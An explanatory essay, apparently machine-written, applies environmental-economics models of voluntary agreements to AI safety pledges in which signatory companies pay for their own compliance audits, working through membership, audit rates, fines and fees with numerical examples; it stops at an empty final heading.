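# AI safety pledges whose signatories pay for their own audits: when they form, how they are enforced and who joins

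## What it means for signatories to pay for their own audits

A safety pledge is a voluntary agreement among companies to limit a risky activity or to take stated safety measures. Most experience with such agreements comes from pollution control. Governments and polluting industries had signed hundreds of them by the early 2000s, many in Europe, according to Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003). Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the AI developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The text doesn't specify who pays the experts or what happens to a company that skips the tests.

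One way to fund the audits of a safety pledge is self-financed auditing, in which the companies that have joined the pledge pay for the checks on their own compliance. This expense is part of the cost of joining, so a company will consider it when deciding whether to sign.

### Why a company gains when others keep the pledge

A company can benefit from its rivals' caution in two ways. First, that caution makes a disaster less likely, and a disaster at any one developer may hurt them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the danger to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, because a single careless developer could make the public lose trust in the whole industry. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model an extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of both AI firms in the market. Second,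 a government may spare an industry a tax or regulation if the industry reaches a target on its own. Every company in the industry then benefits, whether or not it helped reach the target.

Dawson and Segerson illustrate the second case with an example of two polluting firms, which can be adapted to AI. Suppose that two identical developers, A and B, each sell ten AI products a year without putting them through a set of agreed safety tests, and that each earns $100 million. Because testing costs money and delays sales, the first product a developer tests lowers its profit by $1 million, the second by $3 million, the third by $5 million and so on. The government wants to reduce the number of untested products from 20 to 16, and will charge $4 million for every untested product unless the two developers meet that target voluntarily. If charged, each developer would test two products, which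 would lower its profit by $4 million, pay $32 million in tax on the other eight and keep $64 million.

| Profits in $ million | B signs | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| **A stays out** | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 (the tax applies) |

If both sign, they share the work and earn 96 each. But B can earn more by staying out. A must then cut to six untested products to reach the target alone, while B keeps selling ten. A still has no reason to leave the pledge, since it earns 84 by staying and would earn only 64 under the tax. The example therefore ends with one signatory and one outsider (a company in the same industry that has not joined), but it doesn't determine which developer gets to be the more profitable outsider.

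B is free riding because it benefits from A's restraint without sharing the burden. The threatened tax is the fallback, the rule the government will impose if the pledge fails. It is a charge on each unit of the risky activity the government wants to reduce. The fallback could instead be a licence, a government permission that the activity legally requires and that is granted only on stated conditions. For example, a developer might have to show a regulator its test results before it could sell anything. A developer can carry on as before if it pays the tax, but it cannot pay to avoid the licence's conditions.

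### Joining is one decision and complying another

So far A has kept its word. But suppose the government has shelved the tax and nobody can see inside A's offices. A could sign, announce a limit of six untested products and secretly keep selling ten, which would earn it 100 instead of the 84 it would earn by complying.

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, treat staying out of an agreement and cheating after joining as separate forms of free riding. As examples of cheating, they cite hundreds of infractions a year under the convention on trade in endangered species, and customs officers still intercepting ozone-damaging gases banned by the Montreal Protocol. Scholars disagree about how much cheating matters. Some point to treaties that countries mostly obey without any formal enforcement. Others reply that countries are careful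 to promise little in treaties that nobody enforces. Similarly, an AI pledge with a perfect compliance record may have required little of its signatories.

Economists had an argument for ignoring cheating, which McEvoy and Stranlund attribute to the environmental economist Scott Barrett. If everyone can see what everyone else does, a signatory that cheats is in the same position as one that has left. The others notice, find the agreement no longer worth keeping, and abandon it, so no one gains by signing and then cheating. This argument is sound only if outsiders can observe conduct at no cost, and AI development fits that condition poorly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that a model can do harm without leaving the company that built it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual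 restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

A pledge therefore needs audits, which are outside checks on whether signatories have done what they pledged. The body that carries out audits and penalises breaches is the enforcer. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, this was the Compliance Committee, which was elected by the member countries and could cut a violator's emissions quota for the following period. With an enforcer in place, A has to weigh the extra $16 million from cheating against the chance of a penalty. Its choice then depends on the size of the penalty and the audit rate, which is the probability that a given signatory is audited in a given period.

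### Who can pay for the checks

Each signatory can hire its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. The White House Accord of September 2026 is close to this model, since each company is to work with an outside auditor and, as Kumari reports in *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common one. But a company that picks its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

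Signatories can also pay into a common fund, which an enforcer uses to audit whichever of them it chooses. In the model in McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, all members contribute the same amount and the enforcer picks the firms to audit at random. Members pay before they choose how to behave, and anyone can see whether a company has paid, so a company cannot promise the money and then withhold it, as it could with its promises about conduct. An insurer might run something similar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* includes a proposal for compulsory insurance under which the insurer becomes the industry's central self-regulator. Premiums would then replace the fund, though a company could no longer decline to take part.

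If the government pays for the audits, a signatory is still audited but pays nothing. Dawson and Segerson left enforcement out of their model, and McEvoy and Stranlund point out that one can read it as a case in which the government pays the whole cost of enforcement.

Donors are the remaining source of money. Brundage and colleagues propose that philanthropists, along with AI companies, investors and insurers, fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. A signatory pays nothing for its audit whether a foundation or the taxpayer funds it. Unlike a government, though, a foundation cannot threaten anyone with a tax, and it may lose interest.

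Self-financed auditing can mean either that signatories hire auditors privately or that they pay into a common fund. The theory was developed for a common fund with an enforcer that nobody can bribe or dismiss. Its results apply to privately hired auditors only to the extent that those auditors are equally independent.

### Where the theory comes from

Economic research on this subject began with cartels, groups of firms that hold back output to raise the price. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied them in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. Firms outside a cartel sell at the higher price without holding back output, so they earn more than the members do. This seems to give members a reason to keep leaving until no cartel remains.

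If the number of firms is finite, a member may lose by leaving, because its departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price, which may cost it more than its new freedom brings in. D'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A pledge's number of signatories is stable if it passes both tests. They proved that a finite industry of identical firms always has a stable cartel, whereas an industry of infinitely many tiny firms never does, because no single departure moves the price. A stable cartel can still be small, and in their worked example it has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

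*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the approach to treaties between states. No third party can enforce a treaty on a sovereign country, so the members themselves must want to keep the agreement. Economists kept the term "self-enforcing", though it is slightly misleading. It describes an agreement that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, and most economists who used it assumed that members did as they had promised.

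Dawson and Segerson then applied the idea to a single industry under threat of a tax. In their model, a signatory stays in if its departure would cause the tax to be imposed on every firm, including itself, much as the prospect of a falling price keeps a firm in a cartel. They found that part of the industry would join and meet the target, while the rest would avoid the tax without contributing.

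McEvoy and Stranlund kept the industry, the target and the tax, but they let signatories cheat and made them pay an enforcer to stop it. They wrote that nobody had rigorously addressed the obvious point that even a voluntary policy needs enforcement. They asked when a pledge can still form if its members pay for the audits, how many firms will join, and whether it can ever reach the target at a lower total cost than the tax. The working paper dates from 2007, and they published a version in 2010 under a slightly shorter title.

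### From pollution to AI

Applying this work to AI requires an equivalent of emissions. The most natural candidate is the amount of development or deployment a company does without the agreed safeguards. In the example, this was the number of untested products. It could equally be the computing power used for training runs without the agreed monitoring, or the number of months staff use a new model before anyone outside has examined it. The government's target becomes a ceiling on the industry's total, and a signatory cuts its "emissions" either by adding the safeguards or by developing or deploying less.

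The analogy is imperfect in several ways. McEvoy and Stranlund assume a pollutant that mixes evenly in the air, so only the total matters and signatories can make up for an outsider by cutting their own emissions further, as A did for B. AI risk may not add up like that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the more capable of two firms has gone beyond a safety threshold, and caution by the other firm does not offset it. If AI risk works more like this, a pledge without the leading developer achieves little, however many others sign.

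The polluters in the model also get nothing from cleaner air and gain only by escaping the tax. AI developers may have their own stake in avoiding a disaster, in which case the size of the risk changes the kind of problem they face. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) sets out a simple game in which two players each decide whether to let AI systems start improving themselves. When the risk is low, both do well to go ahead. When it is moderate, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to go ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. When the risk is high enough, going ahead is a mistake even for a player who thinks only of itself, and a pledge would add little. But if a second reckless player adds nothing to the danger the first has created, each holds back only as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so the players need reassurance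 more than punishment.

Competition, however, probably makes restraint more costly for an AI developer than McEvoy and Stranlund's pollution model allows for. In their model, a polluter's profit depends only on its own emissions, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose customers to a rival that does not.

In the basic model, an audit reveals without error whether a firm has complied. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The pollution model therefore offers only predictions about AI pledges, which experiments and the record of other industries may or may not support.

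### What a designer has to settle

Anyone drafting a pledge must first check that it will form, which requires some number of signatories at which each is at least as well off as under the fallback. Such a number existed for A and B when the government wanted 16 untested products. If it had wanted 12, a lone signatory would have had to cut to two and would have earned $36 million, exactly what it would have kept under the higher tax needed to reach that target. Both developers might then have stayed out and paid the tax.

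The designer next has to work out how many companies will join, which can be read from a table for two companies but takes a formula for twenty. The designer then has to decide how often to check the signatories, what penalty to set, and who pays for the checks. These choices affect the answers to the earlier questions, because a company considers the cost of the checks before it signs.

A pledge can form, hold and meet its target and still do worse than a tax or a licence. With one signatory and one outsider, developers A and B earn $184 million between them. Under the tax they would earn $192 million before paying it, and the payment is a transfer to the government rather than a loss. The pledge reaches the same 16 untested products but costs $8 million more than necessary, because one developer does all the cutting.

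## Counting the firms that must join when checks are free

A table of profits was enough to show what two developers would do. Dawson and Segerson proved their results for an industry of any size. McEvoy and Stranlund restated the model with a specific profit formula, which makes it possible to calculate how many firms will sign. In this version, checks cost signatories nothing and every signatory complies.

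### What the tax would cost a firm

The industry has n identical firms. Each chooses an amount e of the risky activity, such as the number of products it sells untested, and earns a profit of

π(e) = β + be − b″e²/2.

Here β is the profit of a firm that avoids the risky activity, b is the rate at which the first small amount of activity adds to profit, and b″ is the rate at which that gain shrinks as activity increases. With no tax or pledge, a firm expands the activity until more of it would add nothing to profit, at e = b/b″.

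Suppose the government threatens to tax each unit of activity at t. A taxed firm would stop where another unit is worth only t to it, at e = (b − t)/b″. Each firm would cut t/b″ units, and the industry would cut nt/b″. The government's target is the remaining total, n(b − t)/b″. It will drop the tax if the industry gets down to that target on its own.

Under the tax, a firm would lose t²/(2b″) in profit on the activity it gave up and pay t(b − t)/b″ in tax on the activity it kept. Its total loss would be t(2b − t)/(2b″).

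In an example with ten firms, b = b″ = 1 and t = 0.3, each firm starts at one unit of activity and would cut to 0.7 under the tax. It would lose 0.045 in profit from the cut and 0.21 from the tax payment, a total of 0.255, or $25.5 million if one unit of profit is $100 million. Most of the loss is the tax payment, which firms can keep if they reach the target without the tax.

### What each signatory must give up

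Outsiders carry on as before, so the signatories have to make the whole cut of nt/b″. If s firms sign and share it equally, each cuts nt/(s·b″). In the example the total cut is three units, so each signatory cuts 3/s. Two firms could not cut three units even if they stopped completely.

Each further cut costs a firm more than the last, as it did for A and B. The total cost to each signatory rises with the square of its cut and is n²t²/(2s²b″), or 4.5/s² in the example.

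| Signatories | Cut by each | Loss to each | Compared with the tax (0.255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.500 | worse |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.281 | worse |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.180 | better |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.125 | better |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.045 | better |

Firms will go through with the pledge only if it costs them no more than the tax would, which requires

n²t²/(2s²b″) ≤ t(2b − t)/(2b″).

Cancelling the common terms and solving for s gives s ≥ n·√(t/(2b − t)). The right-hand side is the smallest viable membership, meaning the fewest signatories needed for each to be at least as well off as under the fallback. In the example it is 4.2, so the pledge needs five firms.

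The formula gives a fixed share of the industry, about 42 per cent when t is 0.3 and b is 1, so a hundred firms would need 43 signatories after rounding up. Rounding matters more when there are few firms. Three firms would need two signatories, or two-thirds of the industry.

### Why the pledge settles at five

With five signatories, each loses 0.18. If one leaves, the other four would each have to lose 0.281 to reach the target. They would rather pay the tax, so they give up the pledge, and every firm, including the one that left, loses 0.255. Leaving therefore increases that firm's loss by 0.075. Each of the five is pivotal, meaning that the pledge survives only if that firm stays.

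A sixth signatory would remove this pressure. Each of the six would lose 0.125, but any one of them could leave and lose nothing, relying on the other five to continue. Likewise, a firm outside a group of five has no reason to join, since it would lose 0.125 and the five already prevent the tax. Five is therefore the only stable number of signatories that meets the target, and the other five firms benefit without joining.

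For simplicity, McEvoy and Stranlund allow the number of signatories to be a fraction. Signatories then earn exactly what they would have under the tax, and outsiders get all the gains from avoiding the tax. When the number is rounded up to a whole firm, each signatory also gains slightly.

All of this depends on the remaining signatories being free to abandon the pledge. Dawson and Segerson explain why in an endnote, which developers A and B can illustrate. Suppose the government wanted to cut the number of untested products from 20 to ten, which would take a tax of $10 million on each. If both developers sign, they earn $75 million each. If B leaves and A still has to meet the target alone, A must stop selling untested products entirely and earns nothing, while B earns $100 million. B would therefore leave, and A, expecting this, would not sign. But if A may also withdraw, B's departure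 leads the government to impose the tax and B earns only $25 million, so both stay. A pledge that holds signatories to the industry's target whatever the others do can therefore be harder to form than one that lets them withdraw when too few remain.

Five firms still have to sign. If nobody else has signed, it is sensible for a firm to stay out too, because it cannot reach the target alone. Dawson and Segerson prove that zero membership is also stable whenever a lone signatory would do no better than under the tax. They expect firms to avoid this outcome because the pledge makes some of them better off and none worse off. That may be optimistic, since every firm would prefer to be one of the five outsiders and may wait for others to sign. In McEvoy and Stranlund's version, at least, early signatories take no risk, because they don't carry out the cuts if too few firms join.

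As with A and B, the calculation doesn't determine which firms will sign, and differences between the firms may not either. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two unequal firms in which either could be the only signatory, including the one for which cutting emissions is more expensive.

### A heavier or lighter tax

In the model, the tax is just high enough to bring the industry down to the government's target, so a higher tax goes with a stricter target. With the same ten firms, the numbers change as follows.

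| Tax rate | Units the industry must give up | Loss to each firm under the tax | Signatories needed | Loss to each signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 3 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.255 | 5 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.347 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.455 | 8 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.495 | 10 | 0.405 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.500 | 10 | 0.500 |

More firms join as the tax rises because the cost of reaching the target grows faster than the damage from the tax. The last row shows a complete ban, where every firm has to sign and none gains from signing, because a firm with no risky activity would have paid no tax anyway.

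In this table, a harsher threat brings in more members only because the target changes too. For a fixed target, a harsher threat makes a pledge easier to form and leaves more firms outside it. Suppose the government still wants the industry to give up three units, but threatens a rule that would cost each firm 0.5 instead of 0.255. Three signatories are then enough, since each would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to avoid the rule. If the rule would cost each firm only 0.1, the pledge needs seven.

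The other extreme is a rule that requires each firm to give up 0.3 units but lets it choose the cheapest way to do so. Each firm would lose 0.045, the same as in a pledge that all ten had signed. Dawson and Segerson find that under such a threat only full membership can meet the target. They also point out that nobody would then have a reason to want the pledge, because it would save neither the firms nor the government anything. For firms to prefer a pledge, the fallback must burden them with more than the restraint it requires, and in the basic model that extra burden is the tax payment.

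For free riding to be worthwhile, the fallback must also apply to signatories and outsiders alike. Dawson and Segerson mention programmes in which the government taxes only the firms that refuse to take part. Under such a tax, all ten firms in the example would sign, since joining the other nine would cost a firm 0.045 and staying out would cost it 0.255. But the government would have to know what each firm was doing, whereas with an all-or-nothing threat it has to measure only the industry's total.

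### When firms doubt the threat

So far the firms have been certain that the tax will follow if the pledge fails. Suppose instead that they think it will follow with probability p. *Participation in and Compliance with Public Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Xepapadeas and Passa, 2004) models each firm as comparing its profit inside a programme with an average of its profits with and without legislation, weighted by how likely it thinks legislation is. For the ten firms, the same comparison means that the pledge must cost a signatory no more than p × 0.255.

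The pledge needs six signatories when the chance is 50 per cent and nine when it is 25 per cent. Below about 18 per cent, the pledge cannot form, because even with ten signatories each would lose more by keeping it than it would expect to lose without it. Moderate doubt thus increases membership, because it makes the pledge less attractive and more firms must share the burden before it is worth keeping. Anything else that makes signing less attractive, including an audit fee, also tends to increase membership.

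In practice, the government and the firms may lower the target before more firms join. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied agreements in which a regulator and a firm negotiate the amount of restraint under the threat of a law. With a single firm, they found that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but that a less probable law generally leads to less restraint. If the law is probable enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though it may not. With several firms, free riding makes any agreement less likely. In the ten-firm example, if the chance of the tax were one in ten, the firms could not meet the target of three units, but all ten together would accept cuts of up to about 2.3 units. A government that wanted to announce an agreement might accept the smaller cuts.

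A delay in imposing the tax also weakens the threat. Dawson and Segerson assume for simplicity that the government detects a failure and imposes the tax at once. Suppose instead that the tax takes time to pass, that every year is like the ten-firm example, and that a signatory looks five years ahead. If it leaves the group of five, it saves 0.18 a year until the tax arrives, then loses 0.075 a year compared with staying. If the tax takes one year to pass, leaving saves 0.18 and costs 0.30, so the firm stays. If the tax takes two years, and legislatures often need longer, leaving saves 0.36 and costs only 0.225, so the firm leaves and the pledge collapses.

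The chance of legislation may depend on what the firms do. In one version of Xepapadeas and Passa's model, firms believe that a law becomes less likely as more of them join, so the last few have little to fear from staying out. A regulator that commits in advance to suitable odds of legislation can bring in the whole industry. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the odds depend on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists, and an agreement that improves on having none still always emerges. A study by Benoît Monin, Michael Tomz and a colleague, described by Stanford GSB (2019), examined whether firms exceed what the law requires in order to reduce support for stricter rules. If this works, an industry can avert legislation with a visible step that falls well short of the target, and the calculation no longer holds.

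### Whether threats work in practice

Some real agreements began with a threat. Dawson and Segerson cite German energy companies, which made voluntary agreements when the government threatened a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms, which lobbied for agreements on packaging waste because they faced a credible packaging tax. These cases show that a threat can lead firms to seek an agreement, but not how often it does, since threats that produced no agreement rarely appear on a list of agreements.

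Some evidence also supports the predicted split between signatories and free riders. A European Environment Agency survey quoted by Dawson and Segerson found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements that trade associations had joined on their behalf. The agency worried that this could cause a whole agreement to collapse. In the model, five free riders don't threaten the agreement, because the signatories have already allowed for them. Suijs (2019) reached a similar result in a model of corporate disclosure, where firms can often deter regulation only if some disclose more than others.

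The American metal-finishing industry fits the theory less well. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, found that emissions fell more where the threat of regulation was greater, among participants and non-participants alike. They found no robust evidence that joining the voluntary programme had reduced emissions. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, an outsider has no reason to cut anything. Perhaps the metal finishers expected regulation whatever the programme achieved and prepared for it, in which case the threat would have worked without the programme.

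A threat can change behaviour even if the government never carries it out. In 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but legal challenges and a change of administration kept them from taking effect. According to The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018), the proposal still prompted companies to act on climate. The underlying research covered Fortune Global 500 companies from 2011 to 2015 and measured whether they voluntarily disclosed their carbon emissions. Disclosing emissions is usually much cheaper than cutting them, so the finding only weakly supports a model in which signatories give up more than half of their risky activity.

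It is somewhat clearer what happens without a serious threat. In their review, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) concluded that mandatory rules typically have a strong positive effect and that voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to achieve much. Xepapadeas and Passa quote a Canadian government report in which industries that relied on self-monitoring or voluntary compliance had a compliance rating of 60 per cent, against 94 per cent for industries under federal regulation and regular inspection. The second group had both rules and inspections, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

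Governments also tend to choose voluntary agreements when the threat of a tax is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that they may turn to programmes offering publicity and modest technical help because political opposition has made a tax infeasible. Firms can see that opposition too, and some of them may have organised it. Dawson and Segerson's result requires a government that could pass the tax and is prepared to hold off. A government that offers a pledge because it cannot pass the tax has no such threat to make, so in the ten-firm example the only stable number of signatories would be zero.

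## Adding the audit bill: how often to audit, what each member pays and how many join

When checks were free and every signatory complied, the pledge settled at five of the ten firms. In McEvoy and Stranlund's full model, signatories can cheat and must pay for the audits that deter cheating.

### The order of events

The model has four stages. First, each firm decides on its own whether to join. The firms that join then decide together whether to go ahead. If they do, each pays a fee to the enforcer and the government drops the tax. If they don't, no one pays the fee, the government imposes the tax and the game ends. In the third stage, every firm chooses its level of risky activity. Outsiders carry on as before, while signatories can keep to the agreed ceiling or exceed it. Finally, the enforcer audits a random sample of signatories and fines any it finds above the ceiling.

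Collecting the fee in advance prevents a signatory from promising it and then withholding it. It also avoids a problem that arises when signatories police each other. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model an AI race in which a team that has kept its promise can slow down a partner that broke it, by giving up some of its own speed. A team can then free ride in another way, by keeping its promise but leaving the punishing to others. McEvoy and Stranlund's signatories cannot leave enforcement to others, because the pledge goes ahead only if every signatory pays the fee.

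Economists solve a model like this from the last stage backwards, because each decision depends on what is expected to follow. Firms decide whether to join based on the fee they expect, the group sets the fee based on the activity it expects signatories to choose, and signatories choose their activity based on the audits they expect.

### How often the enforcer must audit

If s firms sign, each has to cut its activity by nt/(s·b″). The profit formula implies that a firm at the resulting ceiling could earn a further nt/s per unit by going slightly over it. In the ten-firm example with nine signatories, each signatory cuts a third of a unit and would at first earn 0.33 per unit of extra activity.

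The enforcer fines a signatory f for each unit above the ceiling. If ρ is the audit rate, a unit of cheating costs ρf on average, and a signatory complies as long as this is at least as much as the unit would earn:

ρf ≥ nt/s.

Because audits cost money, the enforcer carries out no more of them than it needs, so the audit rate is

ρ = nt/(s·f).

If f is 1, the enforcer has to audit a third of the nine signatories in each period. With only five signatories, each would have to cut 0.6 units and would be more tempted to cheat, so the enforcer would have to audit 60 per cent of them. The rate falls as membership grows because each signatory gives up less, but the number of audits is three per period in both cases.

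Because the audit rate can't go above one, the fine f must be at least the tax rate of 0.3, even if all ten firms sign. With a smaller fine, a signatory would gain by cheating even if the enforcer audited it every time, however cheap the audits were.

The audit rate also has to deter the smallest breach, which is the most profitable per unit. If one of the nine signatories went all the way back to one unit of activity, it would gain only 0.056 and expect to pay 0.111 in fines. A flat fine of 0.333 for any breach, the most this firm could owe under the per-unit fine, would therefore deter every breach with half as many audits. But it would punish a trivial breach as heavily as complete disregard of the pledge.

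### What each signatory pays

Suppose that each unit of money a signatory pays raises its own chance of an audit by α. A fee of x then produces an audit rate of αx, and the fee that pays for the necessary rate is

x = nt/(s·αf).

The enforcement strength αf is the audit probability bought per unit of money, α, multiplied by the largest available penalty, f. It is set to 2 here. If f is 1, one audit costs 0.5, or $50 million when a unit of profit is $100 million. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at £66 million, which would not pay for two such audits. The exaggerated cost makes the effects easier to see in a small industry, and any other combination of audit cost and penalty with the same αf leads to the same fees.

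The total audit bill is nt/(αf), or 1.5 in the example, however many firms sign. The signatories split the bill equally, and each also bears the loss from cutting its own activity.

| Signatories | Loss from the cut | Audit fee | Total loss | Compared with the tax (0.255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.480 | worse |
| 7 | 0.092 | 0.214 | 0.306 | worse |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.258 | slightly worse |
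| 9 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.222 | better |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.150 | 0.195 | better |

The five firms that were enough when checks were free would now lose almost twice as much as under the tax.

The fee falls as membership grows only because the signatories divide a fixed total cut among themselves. In McEvoy and Stranlund's earlier model of treaties, a country either cuts its pollution or doesn't. It gains the same amount by cheating however many others have joined, so its fee stays the same too. Many AI promises are similar. A developer that has promised to have outsiders examine every new model has as much work to do, and is as tempted to skip it, with twenty fellow signatories as with two.

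### Why signatories want a heavy penalty

Honest signatories never pay a fine in the basic model, so a higher fine costs them nothing and reduces their fee. Doubling f from 1 to 2 would let the enforcer audit half as often and cut the fee for each of nine signatories from 0.167 to 0.083. McEvoy and Stranlund conclude that the signatories would all agree on the highest fine available. They note that this idea is common in the economics of law enforcement, where it applies to people who are indifferent to risk. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also finds, in simulations, that the best audit rates fall as the penalty rises.

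The savings shrink as the fine grows. Doubling the fine again, from 2 to 4, would save each of the nine signatories only 0.042. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits that check whether AI companies delete data on request, similarly finds that past a certain level, higher fines add less and less to compliance.

Real companies may be less keen on heavy fines, since auditors make mistakes. Higher fines come with fewer audits, so an honest company's expected loss from wrongful fines need not increase. But those fines would be rarer and larger, and a single one could bankrupt a start-up.

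A designer should also count only the penalty the enforcer could impose. Signatories in the model cannot avoid a fine by resigning, but signatories to a voluntary pledge might. McEvoy and Stranlund mention expulsion from a trade association as a possible sanction. How much expulsion would hurt an AI developer depends on what membership is worth to it.

### When the bill stops a pledge from forming

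A pledge has its best chance of forming when every firm signs, since both the cut and the fee are then at their smallest. Each firm would cut exactly as much as it would under the tax, so it only has to compare two payments. The audit fee would be t/(αf) and the tax payment t(b − t)/b″. A pledge can therefore form only if

b − t ≥ b″/(αf).

In the example the left-hand side is 0.7, so the enforcement strength must be at least 1.43. At a strength of 2, ten signatories would each pay a fee of 0.15 to avoid a tax payment of 0.21. At a strength of 1.4, the fee would be 0.214, and each firm would lose 0.259 in total under the pledge, against 0.255 under the tax. Even ten signatories are not enough in that case, so the firms give up the pledge and the government imposes the tax.

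Dawson and Segerson found that a pledge could always replace the tax if audits were free. When signatories pay for the audits, poor auditing methods or weak penalties can rule out a pledge that every firm would otherwise have wanted.

Doubt about the threatened tax is also more likely to stop a full pledge from forming when members pay for their audits. With free audits, a full pledge costs each firm 0.045 and can form if the firms think the tax is at least 18 per cent likely. With paid audits and an enforcement strength of 2, it costs each firm 0.195, so they must think the tax is at least 76 per cent likely, and few legislatures could make a threat that convincing.

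### Why nine firms join instead of five

To find how many signatories the pledge needs, add the fee to the cost of the cut and require that the total be no more than the loss under the tax:

n²t²/(2s²b″) + nt/(s·αf) ≤ t(2b − t)/(2b″).

Writing k for b″/(αf) and rearranging gives a quadratic condition on s:

(2b − t)s² − 2nks − n²t ≥ 0.

The smallest positive s that satisfies it is

s = n[k + √(k² + t(2b − t))]/(2b − t).

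If audits cost nothing, k is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one, n·√(t/(2b − t)). Any positive k makes the result larger. In the example, k is 0.5 and the result is 8.07, which is why eight signatories are just too few and nine are enough.

Nine members is stable for the same reason that five was. If one of the nine leaves, the remaining eight would each lose 0.258 by continuing, but only 0.255 under the tax. They would therefore accept the tax, and the firm that left would also lose 0.255, instead of the 0.222 it would have lost by staying. The tenth firm has no reason to join, because the other nine already prevent the tax.

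The weaker the enforcement, the more firms have to share the bill.

| Enforcement strength (αf) | Signatories needed | Fee for each | Total loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks are free | 5 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| 1.4 | no pledge | – | – |

The fee raises membership in the same way as doubt about the tax, although McEvoy and Stranlund call the increase surprising. The extra firms sign because the pledge would collapse without them. At a strength of 10, the fee is small enough for the original five firms to absorb, so membership doesn't rise. If membership didn't have to be a whole number of firms, any fee would raise it.

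The extra signatories also don't make the industry any safer in this model. Nine firms together cut the same three units as five would have, and only divide the cuts more evenly. The treaty model is different because every additional member cuts pollution that it would otherwise have emitted. Whether a longer list of signatories improves safety therefore depends on which model the pledge resembles. More signatories mean more safeguards if each AI developer promises safeguards on its own systems, but not if the signatories promise to keep the industry's total risk below a ceiling.

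In the treaty paper, McEvoy and Stranlund discuss the risks of needing more members. Their model assumes that countries coordinate perfectly, but in practice this becomes harder as the required number rises. A country that stays out also gains more, because it avoids the audit fee as well as the cut, and others may resent this enough to refuse an agreement that would have benefited them. In the ten-firm example, nine signatories would have to accept that one outsider loses nothing. At an enforcement strength of 1.5, all ten firms are needed, so any one of them can block the pledge. McEvoy and Stranlund suggested laboratory experiments on how people behave in this position.

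### A limit on how much a pledge can achieve

The condition for forming a pledge also limits how strict its target can be. A stricter target goes with a higher t, which reduces b − t, the left-hand side of the condition. At an enforcement strength of 2, t cannot exceed 0.5, so no self-financed pledge can replace a tax that would cut the industry's activity by more than half. Raising the strength to 10 would allow a cut of up to 90 per cent. In general, the largest share of activity that such a pledge can remove is 1 − b″/(αf·b).

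This happens because the signatories pay for the audits out of the tax they avoid. A stricter target leaves each firm with less activity to tax, but it increases the temptation to cheat and, with it, the audit fee. At a tax rate of 0.5, each of ten signatories would pay 0.25 in audit fees, exactly the amount of tax it avoids.

Once firms pay for their own audits, a complete ban is impossible, however strong the enforcement. With free audits, a ban was just possible, though no firm gained from signing. Any audit fee would leave the firms worse off under the ban than under the tax.

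The limit matters for AI because safety promises often take the form of a ban. A promise to test every model before release, for example, bans untested releases. If the fallback were a tax on untested releases, a developer could avoid it by testing everything, without joining a pledge or paying for the pledge's audits. The developer would prefer a self-financed pledge only if the fallback burdened even companies that test everything, for instance by making them wait for a regulator's approval.

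Modest targets are easier, but even the smallest needs more than half of the industry to sign, because the benefit of avoiding the tax and the cost of the audits both shrink with the target. At an enforcement strength of 2 and a tax rate of 0.1, the pledge needs seven signatories, compared with three when audits are free.

### How to read the participation result

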